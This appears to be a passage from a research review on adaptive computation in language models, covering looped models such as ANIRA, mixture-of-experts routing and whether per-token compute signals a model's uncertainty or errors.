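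Choosing which tokens to train on gives less support to the gap. Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on different subsets of its tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher:

| Tokens used in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7% | 21.9% | 19.4% |
| Half, favouring high entropy | 78.6% | 23.8% | 20.7% |
| Half, with the largest gaps | 76.3% | 21.5% | 21.1% |
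| A tenth, favouring high entropy | 70.8% | 21.1% | 19.2% |
| A tenth, with the largest gaps | 74.3% | 19.2% | 15.3% |
| A tenth, with large gaps and low entropy | 76.1% | 21.5% | 17.1% |

Neither entropy nor the teacher-student gap was consistently better for selecting tokens. With half the tokens selected, entropy did better on two of the three benchmarks. With a tenth selected, the gap did better on MATH-500 and worse on both AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. Peng and colleagues got a result more favourable to the gap, but they trained on every token and added an extra loss at the selected fifth. Their student averaged 33.4% over six benchmarks when they selected by divergence and 32.7% when they selected by either model's entropy. These results are only indirect evidence about compute, because training on a token can correct a habit that appears in many other places, and running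 more experts on that token would not have the same effect.

Combining the two entropies may work better than using either alone. Kim and Baek give more weight in training to tokens where the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's. In the invented example, the difference is 0 at the open choice and 1.76 bits at the sum, so this signal picks out the sum, as the gap does. It would miss the "19" example, where the student was confident and the teacher's probabilities were more spread out. *SEAD* (Lee, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses both entropies, and skips the half of tokens on which student and teacher are both confident. Its student averaged 59.5% over six maths benchmarks, compared with 59.2% for ordinary distillation on every token. This fits the idea that training on tokens where both models are confident adds little, although *SEAD* also changed the type of loss on the remaining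 tokens.

All of these methods assume that the teacher is worth following. Liu and colleagues found that uncertainty at a single position was a poor predictor of which of the teacher's suggestions would lead the student to wrong answers. The best of four uncertainty measures had an AUC of 0.57, and the teacher's entropy only 0.51. They argue that the teacher-student gap is unreliable for the same reason, since a gap can arise from a bad suggestion or from several good ones. But they did not measure how well the gap predicts these failures, so their results are evidence only against uncertainty.

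Position in the answer predicted the failures much better, with an AUC of 0.83, although the range is wide (0.66 to 0.95) because there were only 8 harmful cases. The harmful suggestions clustered early, where an error affects everything that follows. ZEDA also runs more experts in the earlier parts of maths and coding responses, where they may help most. Only a comparison of tokens at similar positions could show whether its router responds to a prediction's uncertainty or to its position in the answer.

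## Tests on tasks of known difficulty

Nobody knows how much computation each word of ordinary text needs, so a router's choices can't be checked against a known correct amount. Entropy and the teacher-student gap can't supply that amount, because they come from models too. Some researchers therefore use artificial tasks whose difficulty they can set. Small models trained on such tasks learn to use more compute on harder problems, but a larger model with the same stopping methods did not do so on maths problems written in English.

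### ANIRA's two ways of choosing depth

Moosa and colleagues built a looped model called ANIRA for these tests. Each token goes through an opening layer, then a shared block that repeats up to D times, then a closing layer that makes the prediction. The model has two versions:

- ANIRA-E (early) chooses the number of iterations before the loop starts, from the token's hidden state at that point.
- ANIRA-O (online) makes a stopping decision after each iteration, and halts once the cumulative exit probability reaches 50%.

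Both versions train on

prediction loss + γ·D(q‖p), with p(d) ∝ b⁻ᵈ

where q is the model's probability distribution over depths and p is a fixed prior. When b is above 1, this penalises each expected iteration by γ log b, the same amount for every token. During training, the model draws a depth from q and predicts from the state at that depth, so extra iterations lower the prediction loss only if the model actually runs them. The loss contains no information about difficulty. If harder problems get more iterations, it is because the iterations help more there.

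### What difficulty means here

In the arithmetic task, each operator comes before its two operands, and the model must give the result modulo 23. For example, "+ × 3 5 − 2 9" takes three steps:

1. 3 × 5 = 15
2. 2 − 9 = −7, which is 16 modulo 23
3. 15 + 16 = 31, which is 8 modulo 23

Replacing the 9 with "× 4 9" would add a fourth operator and a fourth step. Difficulty is the number of operators.

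Before a model has done any of the computation, it is about equally uncertain at every level of difficulty. There are 23 possible answers, so its entropy is close to log₂ 23, or 4.5 bits, whether the expression has 3 operators or 16. Computing the answer removes all of that uncertainty, and the levels differ only in how many steps this takes.

The operator count is an imperfect measure of the iterations needed. In the example, a model could work out the product and the difference in the same iteration, so two iterations would be enough. The expression "+ 1 × 2 − 3 4" also has three operators, but they must be applied one after another, so it needs three iterations.

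The other tasks have similar settings:

| Task | What the model must do | Difficulty | Most iterations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | Evaluate an expression | 3 to 16 operators | 14 |
| Graph dependencies | List every node that a given node depends on | 3 to 30 nodes | 6 |
| Steps around a cycle | Find the node K steps further on | K up to 4 | 6 |
| CLRS algorithms | Give the result of sorting, shortest path and so on, without showing the steps | Size of the input | 6 |
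| Artificial grammar | Continue a string of symbols | Measured token by token with a parser | 6 |

### Depth rises with difficulty

Both versions, ANIRA-E and ANIRA-O, used more iterations on harder problems in the arithmetic, graph and cycle tasks, and generally did so on the CLRS algorithms too. Accuracy was 94.3% on arithmetic and 100% on graph dependencies. ANIRA-O used fewer iterations than ANIRA-E on both tasks.

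The increase can be modest. In a regression on the graph task, each additional node added 0.059 iterations per answer token in ANIRA-E and 0.032 in ANIRA-O, with other features held constant. Going from 3 nodes to 30 would therefore add about 1.6 iterations per answer token in ANIRA-E and 0.9 in ANIRA-O.

The pattern also took time to develop. Early in training, both versions increased their depth, often nearly to the maximum, and only later reduced it while keeping their accuracy. A compute log from a partly trained model could therefore show much less variation than one from a fully trained model.

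On the same kind of arithmetic, Popescu and colleagues ran all six loops of their models on every expression and measured the entropy after each loop. Expressions with more operations had higher entropy, with a rank correlation of 1.00 in one model and 0.98 in another. (Values this high presumably come from comparing averages for each number of operations.) The distance the hidden state moved correlated less strongly with the number of operations, at 0.35 and 0.69. Entropy also stayed high for more loops on expressions longer than any in training. So difficulty, entropy and the amount of useful computation rise together on this task.

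### The artificial grammar

The grammar task is closer to language, because difficulty varies from token to token. The strings use three symbols and follow 35 rules. A parser reads each string alongside the model and counts how many half-finished constructions the grammar still allows, a measure called parse-space expansion. It also counts the completed constructions that could end at the current token (parse convergence) and its own arithmetic operations. These are the rank correlations with depth:

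| Parser measure | ANIRA-E | ANIRA-O |
|---|---|---|
| Parse-space expansion | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Multiplications | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Additions | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Parse convergence | −0.26 | −0.11 |

These are fairly strong relations for single tokens. Moosa and colleagues set b to 1 for this task, which removes the penalty on iterations, so the relation didn't depend on pressure to save compute.

However, "depth" here means the predicted number of steps, not the actual number. The correlations also don't control for position. A parser of this kind has more possible constructions to check later in a string, so its counts tend to rise with position.

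Parse-space expansion also differs from next-token entropy, because a token can leave open many constructions that all continue with the same symbol. The rules fix the true probability of every next symbol, so one could calculate the irreducible uncertainty exactly and check whether depth follows it. That would test the relation between compute and uncertainty more directly than ordinary text allows, but Moosa and colleagues report only the parser measures.

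### Work done while reading the question

ANIRA-E also varies its depth while reading an arithmetic expression, before it has to answer. Moosa and colleagues fitted a simple rule to these depths, which explained about 63% of their variance. For the example expression, the rule gives:

| Token | + | × | 3 | 5 | − | 2 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

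The model runs the most iterations at "−", the first token after "× 3 5". The rule adds 0.625 iterations there for each operator in the part just completed, so a first half with more operators would lead to more iterations at that token.

Uncertainty about the next token can't explain this pattern. The expressions are random and the prediction loss covers only answers, so training doesn't reward ANIRA for predicting what comes after the minus sign. The iterations there can only help with the later answer. This is clearer evidence that compute on one token can help with later predictions than Graves had from ordinary text.

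### Surface structure and the state of the algorithm

The two versions base their depth on different information. For the graph task, Moosa and colleagues predicted the depth of each answer token from properties of the node it names, comparing only graphs of the same size. The coefficients are in iterations:

| Property of the node | ANIRA-E | ANIRA-O |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answer nodes that depend on it directly | +0.134 | +0.168 |
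| How deep in the search it lies | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Number of nodes ready to be listed before it | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Number of further nodes it makes ready | −0.079 | −0.286 |

If two nodes differed only in that one was two levels deeper in the search, ANIRA-O would run about 0.6 more iterations on the deeper node, while ANIRA-E would run almost the same number on both. ANIRA-E's iteration count depends mainly on the size of the graph and the number of direct connections, which are visible without carrying out the search, whereas ANIRA-O's changes with how far the search has progressed.

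ANIRA-O also uses the connections, and its coefficient for them is slightly larger than ANIRA-E's. The two differ mainly in the other three rows and in the role of graph size. Dropping graph size from the regression lowers the explained variance by 28 percentage points for ANIRA-E and by 5 for ANIRA-O.

The depth recorded in a compute log can reflect what happened during the computation only if it was chosen while the computation was running. Depth chosen in advance is a forecast based on what similar problems usually need, and it can be wrong for a particular problem.

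### More computation and still wrong

Neither version learned a general algorithm. On the CLRS tasks, accuracy fell sharply at input sizes missing from the training data, while depth continued to follow size. Accuracy fell even at sizes between those used in training, so the limit of six iterations can't be the main reason. Both versions also failed on arithmetic with more than 16 operators, as did a fixed-depth looped model and an ordinary transformer. ANIRA-O's accuracy fell more slowly than the others' but was still low.

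Difficulty, uncertainty and error are separate things. Suppose a model solving "+ × 3 5 − 2 9" takes 2 − 9 to be 7 instead of −7, and so answers 22 instead of 8. It gives 22 a probability of 97% and splits the rest equally among the other 22 possible answers. Its entropy is only 0.33 bits, but the surprisal of the correct answer is 9.5 bits. The model may also have run every available iteration. A high iteration count would correctly indicate that the problem has many steps, but not that the answer is wrong.

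Moosa and colleagues report accuracy and depth at unfamiliar sizes but not entropy, so it is unclear whether ANIRA's wrong answers were confident. In the models Popescu and colleagues tested, uncertainty lasted longer on unfamiliar lengths, which would give at least some warning.

The three also come apart in large models. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, read a prediction from every layer of eight reasoning models and settings, and recorded the layer at which it first came close to the final one. They then calculated the share of tokens in each answer that settled only in about the last 15% of layers. For each model and benchmark, they sorted answers into five groups by this share and correlated it with accuracy. They did the same for other measures:

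| Measure of an answer | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Share of late-settling tokens | 0.69 |
| Confidence (low average entropy) | 0.57 |
| Length in tokens | −0.59 |

Late settling was associated with correct answers, while high entropy was associated with wrong ones, which suggests that late settling is not just another sign of uncertainty. Each correlation used only five groups, so the individual results are unstable, and for late settling they ranged from −0.66 to 0.98. These models run every layer on every token, so Chen and colleagues measured when predictions settled, not how much compute the tokens received.

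### Maths problems written in English

Moosa and colleagues also added both stopping methods to a looped version of Llama and trained it further on about five billion tokens of maths text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems that comes in three versions, the harder two with one or two extra clauses per question. The original looped model ran eight iterations on every token:

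| Problems | Accuracy at fixed depth | ANIRA-E accuracy | ANIRA-E depth | ANIRA-O accuracy | ANIRA-O depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One extra clause | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

The extra clauses cut ANIRA-E's accuracy from 45.7% to 5.8%, while its average depth stayed near 6. Lv and colleagues found a similarly flat pattern on MATH-500, but their model solved nearly all of those problems, whereas the extra clauses made the problems much harder for ANIRA-E.

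The flat depth isn't necessarily a mistake, because an ideal allocator has little reason to run iterations that don't produce more correct answers. With two extra clauses, the fixed-depth model ran all eight iterations on every token and also scored 5.8%.

A problem can also become harder without any single token becoming harder. A model that gets each written step right 80% of the time solves 51% of three-step problems and 26% of six-step problems. This probably explains only part of ANIRA-E's drop in accuracy, and some steps probably did become harder. If the success rate per step were constant and each clause took about the same number of steps, each extra clause would cut accuracy by the same factor. Instead, the first extra clause roughly halved accuracy, and the second cut the remaining accuracy to about a quarter.

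Even then, the response could be hard to see in an average. If 5 tokens in a 150-token answer each got two more iterations, the average would rise by only 0.07 iterations per token.

### Difficulty paid for in longer answers

One objection to these results, and to those on MATH-500, is that a model can use more compute on a hard problem by writing a longer answer, without changing the average per token. Moosa and colleagues don't report answer lengths for GSM-Symbolic, so total compute may well have risen with difficulty.

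Research on models of fixed depth gives this objection some support. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. The long-reasoning versions did not use their later layers more, and Hu and colleagues attribute their better results to the longer text. The objection would also explain why the artificial tasks gave a different result. In the arithmetic task, the answer is a single number, so the model can't write out its steps and has to compute the answer in its loops.

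The objection is a good one about total compute, but it doesn't make per-token compute a better signal. If models respond to difficulty mainly by producing more tokens, the token count would capture most of that difficulty, and the depth log would add little.

### Later layers in fixed-depth models

Even in a model of fixed depth, the later layers could matter more on harder problems. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on the earlier part of a text and measured how much this changed the model's processing of later tokens. From these effects they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

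depth score = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effects are reversed, it is 3. The score did not rise with the difficulty level of MATH problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They used 20 examples at each level.

Hu and colleagues got a similar result across three benchmarks, from everyday language understanding to competition maths. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for example, the divergence between a layer's prediction and the final one fell below half its maximum at layer 60 of 64 on the easiest benchmark, layer 57 on school maths and layer 59 on AIME 2024. But the measure can be erratic. For one small model, it gave layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on AIME.

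Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that loose definitions of difficulty and averaging over many tokens had hidden a real effect. They used short stories about families in which the answer is always one token. If Ann has a son, Ben, and Ben has a daughter, Cara, then working out that Cara is Ann's granddaughter takes two relations. Their stories had between 2 and 10 relations.

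In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for the easier stories than for the harder ones. Smaller models showed little difference. In a second test, Curth and colleagues replaced hidden states from one version of a story with those from another to find which layers moved information between tokens. Models generally used more layers to move this information when the chain of relations was longer. The evidence for existing models is limited, but it suggests that the earlier averages missed an effect of difficulty.

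The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. Answers to harder stories then emerged later in the network, especially in the larger models. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers adjusted only the attention parts, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but their answers emerged at about the same layer regardless of difficulty.

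General models may adapt so little partly because they have to predict open-ended text. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, and some of the models had to predict the question as well as the answer. All the models used more layers for later steps of a calculation, but those that didn't have to predict the question used more of their layers on the answer. Csordás and colleagues suggest that predicting the random questions takes up capacity. They inspected only four examples, but the result fits the idea that predicting irreducibly uncertain text can take up layers that the model could otherwise use for useful computation.

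None of this shows whether additional layers would help on harder problems. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) comes closer by searching for sequences that skip or repeat the layers of an existing model. On maths problems with five levels of difficulty, the average accuracy of the working sequences rose with the number of layers they ran, and the model relied more on non-standard sequences for harder problems. Existing models may therefore be capable of useful computation that their normal single pass doesn't use.

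For single words, the layer at which a prediction settles varies in a way that resembles uncertainty. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that predictions of function words and punctuation settled at earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. In answers such as "New York City", the prediction of the first token settled much later than those of the other two, which are easy to guess after "New".

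But a word can also appear early because the first layers guess common words by default. In Pythia-6.9B, the first layer's top guess was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the last layer. Later layers changed about 80% of those first guesses. A default guess of "the" is correct whenever the right word happens to be "the", even if the model has used little of the context. The function words that Gupta and colleagues found to settle early may therefore do so partly by luck, as well as because they are easy to predict.

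## Reading computation as a signal of uncertainty

If two tokens come from the same model, at the same settings and in the same kind of text, the one that used more layers, loops or experts is somewhat more likely to have come at a point where the model was uncertain. That doesn't mean the token is likely to be wrong. The comparison could help someone who can see these counts but not the model's probabilities. It is unclear whether the counts would add anything for someone who already had the entropy of those probabilities.

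### A test of what compute adds to entropy

A direct test would compare two ways of predicting a model's mistakes, one with compute and one without:

1. Run one adaptive model at one budget, and log the compute and entropy of every token it writes.
2. Mark which tokens are mistakes.
3. On some of the answers, fit a formula that predicts mistakes from entropy, the token itself, its position and the kind of text.
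4. Fit a second formula that also includes compute.
5. Apply both formulas to answers to new questions, and report how much better the second one predicts.

The first formula has to be as good as possible, or compute will look more useful than it is. For example, if the risk of a mistake rises steeply only at high entropy but the formula assumes a straight line, a count that merely reflects entropy could improve the fit by making up for the missing curve. The output also provides measures other than entropy. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which compares a signal from inside a model with signals from its output, uses six output measures, including the highest entropy in an answer, the lowest probability of any top choice and the average gap between the two most likely tokens.

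The hardest step is deciding what counts as a mistake. High surprisal doesn't show that a token is wrong, because either result of a fair coin flip has a surprisal of 1 bit and neither is a mistake. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) used a language model to compare each answer with reference evidence and list the false passages, then marked every token that overlapped one.

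No published study appears to have run the full test, but two come fairly close. Fonseca and colleagues trained a detector on signals from inside mixture-of-experts models, including the router's entropy and the disagreement between experts. Its AUC was up to 0.76 for single false tokens and 0.91 for whole answers. They compared the detector with output entropy but did not include output entropy among its inputs, so the results don't show what the router's signals add to output entropy. They also did not include the number of experts run on a token.

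Pagadala's probe for Ouro combined entropy with the output of the halting gate. But he trained it to predict whether the answer would still change, not whether it was correct, and an answer can stop changing early and still be wrong.

### How often a high-compute token would be a mistake

If compute and entropy had a rank correlation of 0.3, they would share only 9% of their rank variance. If they also followed a joint normal distribution, the token with more compute would have the higher entropy in about 60% of random pairs of tokens. About 22% of the tokens in the top tenth by compute would also be in the top tenth by entropy, compared with 10% by chance.

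Now add some invented error rates. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and gets 10% of the top tenth by entropy wrong, but only 1% of the rest. Suppose also that compute says nothing about mistakes beyond its correlation with entropy. Someone with time to check 1,000 tokens would get these results:

| Tokens checked | Mistakes found, out of 190 | Share of checked tokens that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
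| Chosen at random | 19 | 1.9% |
| Most compute | 30 | 3% |
| Highest entropy | 100 | 10% |

About 97% of the high-compute tokens would be correct, and 160 of the 190 mistakes would be among the other tokens. A stronger correlation would help, but even a compute count that ranked tokens exactly as entropy does would flag nine correct tokens for every mistake.

Compute would add information to entropy if it helped separate wrong tokens from harmless open choices among high-entropy tokens. For example, if the 222 tokens with both high entropy and high compute were wrong 20% of the time, and the other 778 high-entropy tokens about 7% of the time, entropy alone would predict a 10% risk of error for both groups. Using compute as well would reduce the average log loss of the predicted risks on these tokens by about 4%, from 0.469 to 0.449 bits. The test should report this kind of reduction in log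 loss.

At a given entropy, a high count could also mean a lower risk of error, because the extra computation may fix a prediction that would otherwise have been wrong. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that answers with more late-settling tokens tended to be correct more often.

### CARE and the number of experts

*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a method that treats the router's probabilities as a measure of uncertainty and uses them to set the number of experts. The researchers froze a Llama or Qwen model and added 16 small experts to its layers. CARE chooses among these experts by top-p routing, then adds one more if their outputs disagree by 0.7 on the paper's scale, or two more if they disagree by 0.9. A calibration step sets the top-p threshold so that tokens average four experts.

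Saliencro and colleagues report that harder tokens got more experts. They also report an AUC of 0.668 for CARE's uncertainty score, compared with about 0.640 for standard scores that need only one run of the model. These AUCs measure how well the scores distinguished inputs in the ordinary test set from those in a shifted set of harder or more ambiguous inputs, not how well they detected mistakes. Given one input from each set, CARE's score ranked the shifted one as more uncertain about 67% of the time.

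The score doesn't include the number of experts either. It averages the router's entropy and the disagreement between experts over the whole input. Comparing versions of the method shows how little the count rule contributed to detection:

| How the number of experts is set | Accuracy | AUC for shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Four for every token | 52.8% | 0.640 |
| At random, averaging four | 52.1% | 0.640 |
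| From the router's entropy | 53.7% | 0.651 |
| Top-p rule alone | 53.7% | 0.640 |
| Top-p rule plus disagreement | 53.7% | 0.668 |

The top-p rule improved accuracy but did not improve detection over using a fixed number of experts. The improvement in detection came from disagreement, which scored 0.668 even without the router's entropy.

A smaller experiment tested whether declining uncertain questions helped the model avoid mistakes. The model declined the fifth of questions on which it was least certain and answered the rest. On ordinary questions, its accuracy was 54.2% when it used CARE's score to choose which to decline, and 55.1% when it used the top output probability. On shifted questions, accuracy was higher with CARE's score, at 53.5% against 52.0%. CARE's score was still of little use for avoiding mistakes, because CARE's accuracy without declining any questions was already 53.7%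 on the ordinary set and 53.1% on the shifted one.

There is also reason to doubt the paper's figures. Its benchmark tables include 24 comparisons of two older methods, LoRA and DoRA, across different models and tasks, and DoRA scores exactly 0.6 percentage points higher in every one. Separate experiments would almost never produce that pattern, so someone should reproduce the results before anyone relies on them.

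### Router variance and unfamiliar questions

Bayesian routers provide a more direct comparison between uncertainty in the router and uncertainty about the next token. An ordinary router gives each expert a single score. In the most elaborate version that Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, tested, a small network predicts a range of plausible scores for each expert and how the scores vary together. The router draws many sets of scores from these ranges, averages the resulting probabilities and runs the experts that come out on top. The signal of uncertainty is the sum of the variances:

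U = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_N²

This differs from the router's entropy. If a router consistently splits the probability for a token equally between two experts, its entropy is 1 bit, but the variance of its scores can be close to zero.

Li trained a 3-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM on elementary science questions, then measured how well several signals distinguished new questions of that kind from questions in other sets. These are the AUCs:

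| Other questions | Next-token entropy, standard router | Next-token entropy, Bayesian router | Router variance | Entropy of the Bayesian router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, easy | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.609 | 0.615 |
| School science, hard | 0.687 | 0.713 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| Law | 0.783 | 0.843 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| Medicine | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.692 |

Router variance beat the standard model's next-token entropy on three of the four question sets, but it never beat the next-token entropy of the same Bayesian model. Across this router and two simpler Bayesian routers, each tested on the four sets, next-token entropy was better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, though the differences were at most 0.02.

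*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to larger models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Router variance had an average AUC of 0.749 on Granite, 0.773 on Qwen and 0.733 on DeepSeek, compared with 0.659, 0.687 and 0.646 for the router's entropy. The paper concludes that router variance is superior to "standard predictive entropy", but the entropy in its tables is the router's, not that of the model's next-token predictions. Li's earlier figures for Granite give next-token entropy an average AUC of 0.756, slightly better than router variance.

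The two signals could still be worth combining, since they may be accurate on different questions, but neither study tested that. Both studies also measured whether a question was unfamiliar, and a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly or get a familiar one wrong.

A signal designed to measure uncertainty may fail to do so. Another of their routers learned a temperature that was supposed to rise when the choice of experts was unclear, but on Granite this temperature had an average AUC of 0.509, barely better than guessing. Li's explanation is that the term meant to keep the temperature from falling towards zero had little effect during training.

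Evidence from image segmentation also suggests that the final prediction is a better source of uncertainty estimates than the router. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) combined one network trained on city streets with another trained on highways. The router that weighted them had almost the same entropy for familiar and unfamiliar road scenes. The entropy of the combined prediction gave the most consistently well-calibrated uncertainty estimates.

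None of these results is about the amount of compute. The Granite model runs 8 of its 40 experts on every token, so its expert count never changes. Even where the count does vary, it keeps only part of the information in the router's scores. For example, with a top-p threshold of 0.7, a router runs a single expert whether it gives its top expert a probability of 71% or 99%. Good results from router probabilities or variances may therefore not hold for expert counts.

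### Are routers reliable where the model is uncertain?

A compute log depends on the router's decisions, which may be worst on the tokens where a warning would be most useful. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, using correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard maths problems. At each token, they replaced the eight experts chosen in the last layer with each of 32 alternative sets of eight, so the amount of compute stayed the same. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the actual next token.

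They sorted tokens by the average probability under the alternative sets:

| | Confident (over 90%) | Ambiguous (50 to 90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set was the best of all 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On confident tokens, almost any choice of experts, including the router's, was nearly as good as the best alternative. On fragile tokens, the best alternative gave the next token a probability 20.4 percentage points higher than the router's choice did. In three other mixture-of-experts models, this gap ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points.

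The router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with the 3% expected by chance, but it was among the ten best for 36.7% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30.3% expected by chance. One likely reason it was so rarely the best is that the researchers made the alternatives by adding random noise to the router's own scores. The alternatives would then scatter around the router's choice, and a choice in the middle is seldom the very best or the very worst.

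Hindsight also inflates the gap, because the best alternative is picked after the next token is known. Suppose a fair coin flip decides the next token, the router's set gives heads 50%, and the alternatives give it anything from 40% to 60%. Whichever side comes up, some alternative will have given it 60%. The router then appears to fall 10 percentage points short, even though its prediction was exactly right. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the next token was a lucky draw.

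Some of the room for improvement seems real, though. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router to prefer sets of experts that had predicted the next token better. Both models they tried this on became slightly more likely to solve competition problems within a given number of attempts, but the gap on fragile tokens stayed at about 20 points.

They attribute the problem to training, where the next-token loss scores only the experts that ran, so the router doesn't learn whether a different set would have done better on that token. The usual balancing losses don't help, because they depend on how often the model uses each expert overall.

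These models run a fixed number of experts, so the experiment shows only that routers can choose the wrong ones. But a router that also chooses how many to run has much the same problem, because the loss doesn't show what one more or one fewer expert would have done. So a low count on an uncertain token may mean the router missed a chance to improve the prediction, and a high count may mean it ran several experts that didn't help.

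### Why the level depends on the settings

The number of experts used for a token is hard to interpret without knowing the model's settings. In CARE, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the average from 1.92 to 3.96 experts per token. Even with the same model and text, a token with four experts would be typical at the higher threshold but well above average at the lower one.

The kind of text can matter as much. At a single threshold, CARE averaged 4.6 experts on school maths and 4.4 on code, but 3.6 on general knowledge and 3.4 on science questions. In Lv and colleagues' converted Qwen model, code got less compute than prose. A count that is unusually high for code in one model could therefore be ordinary for code in another.

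Some counts also depend on a token's position and on the rest of the batch, as with expert-choice routing. In AVERT, tokens with equal counts can use different layers.

### What a relative reading can offer

Most of these problems become smaller if each token is compared only with tokens from the same model and compute budget, at a similar position and in a similar kind of text. If a token ran 20 layers and its group averaged 16 with a standard deviation of 4, it was one standard deviation above the group's average. That figure is easier to interpret than the raw layer count, but it is still only a weak sign of uncertainty.

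Averages over many tokens are more reliable than single counts. Suppose one set of answers gets 0.3 standard deviations more compute per token than another. The compute spent on a single token would reveal almost nothing about which set it came from. But the average of 100 independent tokens has a standard error of only 0.1 standard deviations, so the difference would be clear. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so in practice it would take more than 100. An operator could use such averages to notice that a model's inputs had changed. A shift in the average would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't measure how uncertain the model had become, because a switch from prose to code would also move the average.

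The best argument for using compute is that recording it takes no extra work and it may be available before the output. A looped model such as ANIRA-E sets a token's depth before the loop starts, so software could in principle send a demanding token to a larger model without waiting for a prediction. The advantage is much smaller when routers make a separate decision at every layer, because the full count is then complete only after the last routed layer. Shortly afterwards, the model produces the probabilities it needs anyway to choose a token, and these give the entropy.

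Compute may be a more useful signal while the model is reading a prompt. Software usually calculates output probabilities only for the prompt's last token, but the routers run on every token. High compute could therefore mark a question as demanding before the model writes anything. On arithmetic expressions, ANIRA-E's depth responded to operators in this way, but it hardly responded to the difficulty of maths problems in English, so the idea still needs testing on ordinary text.
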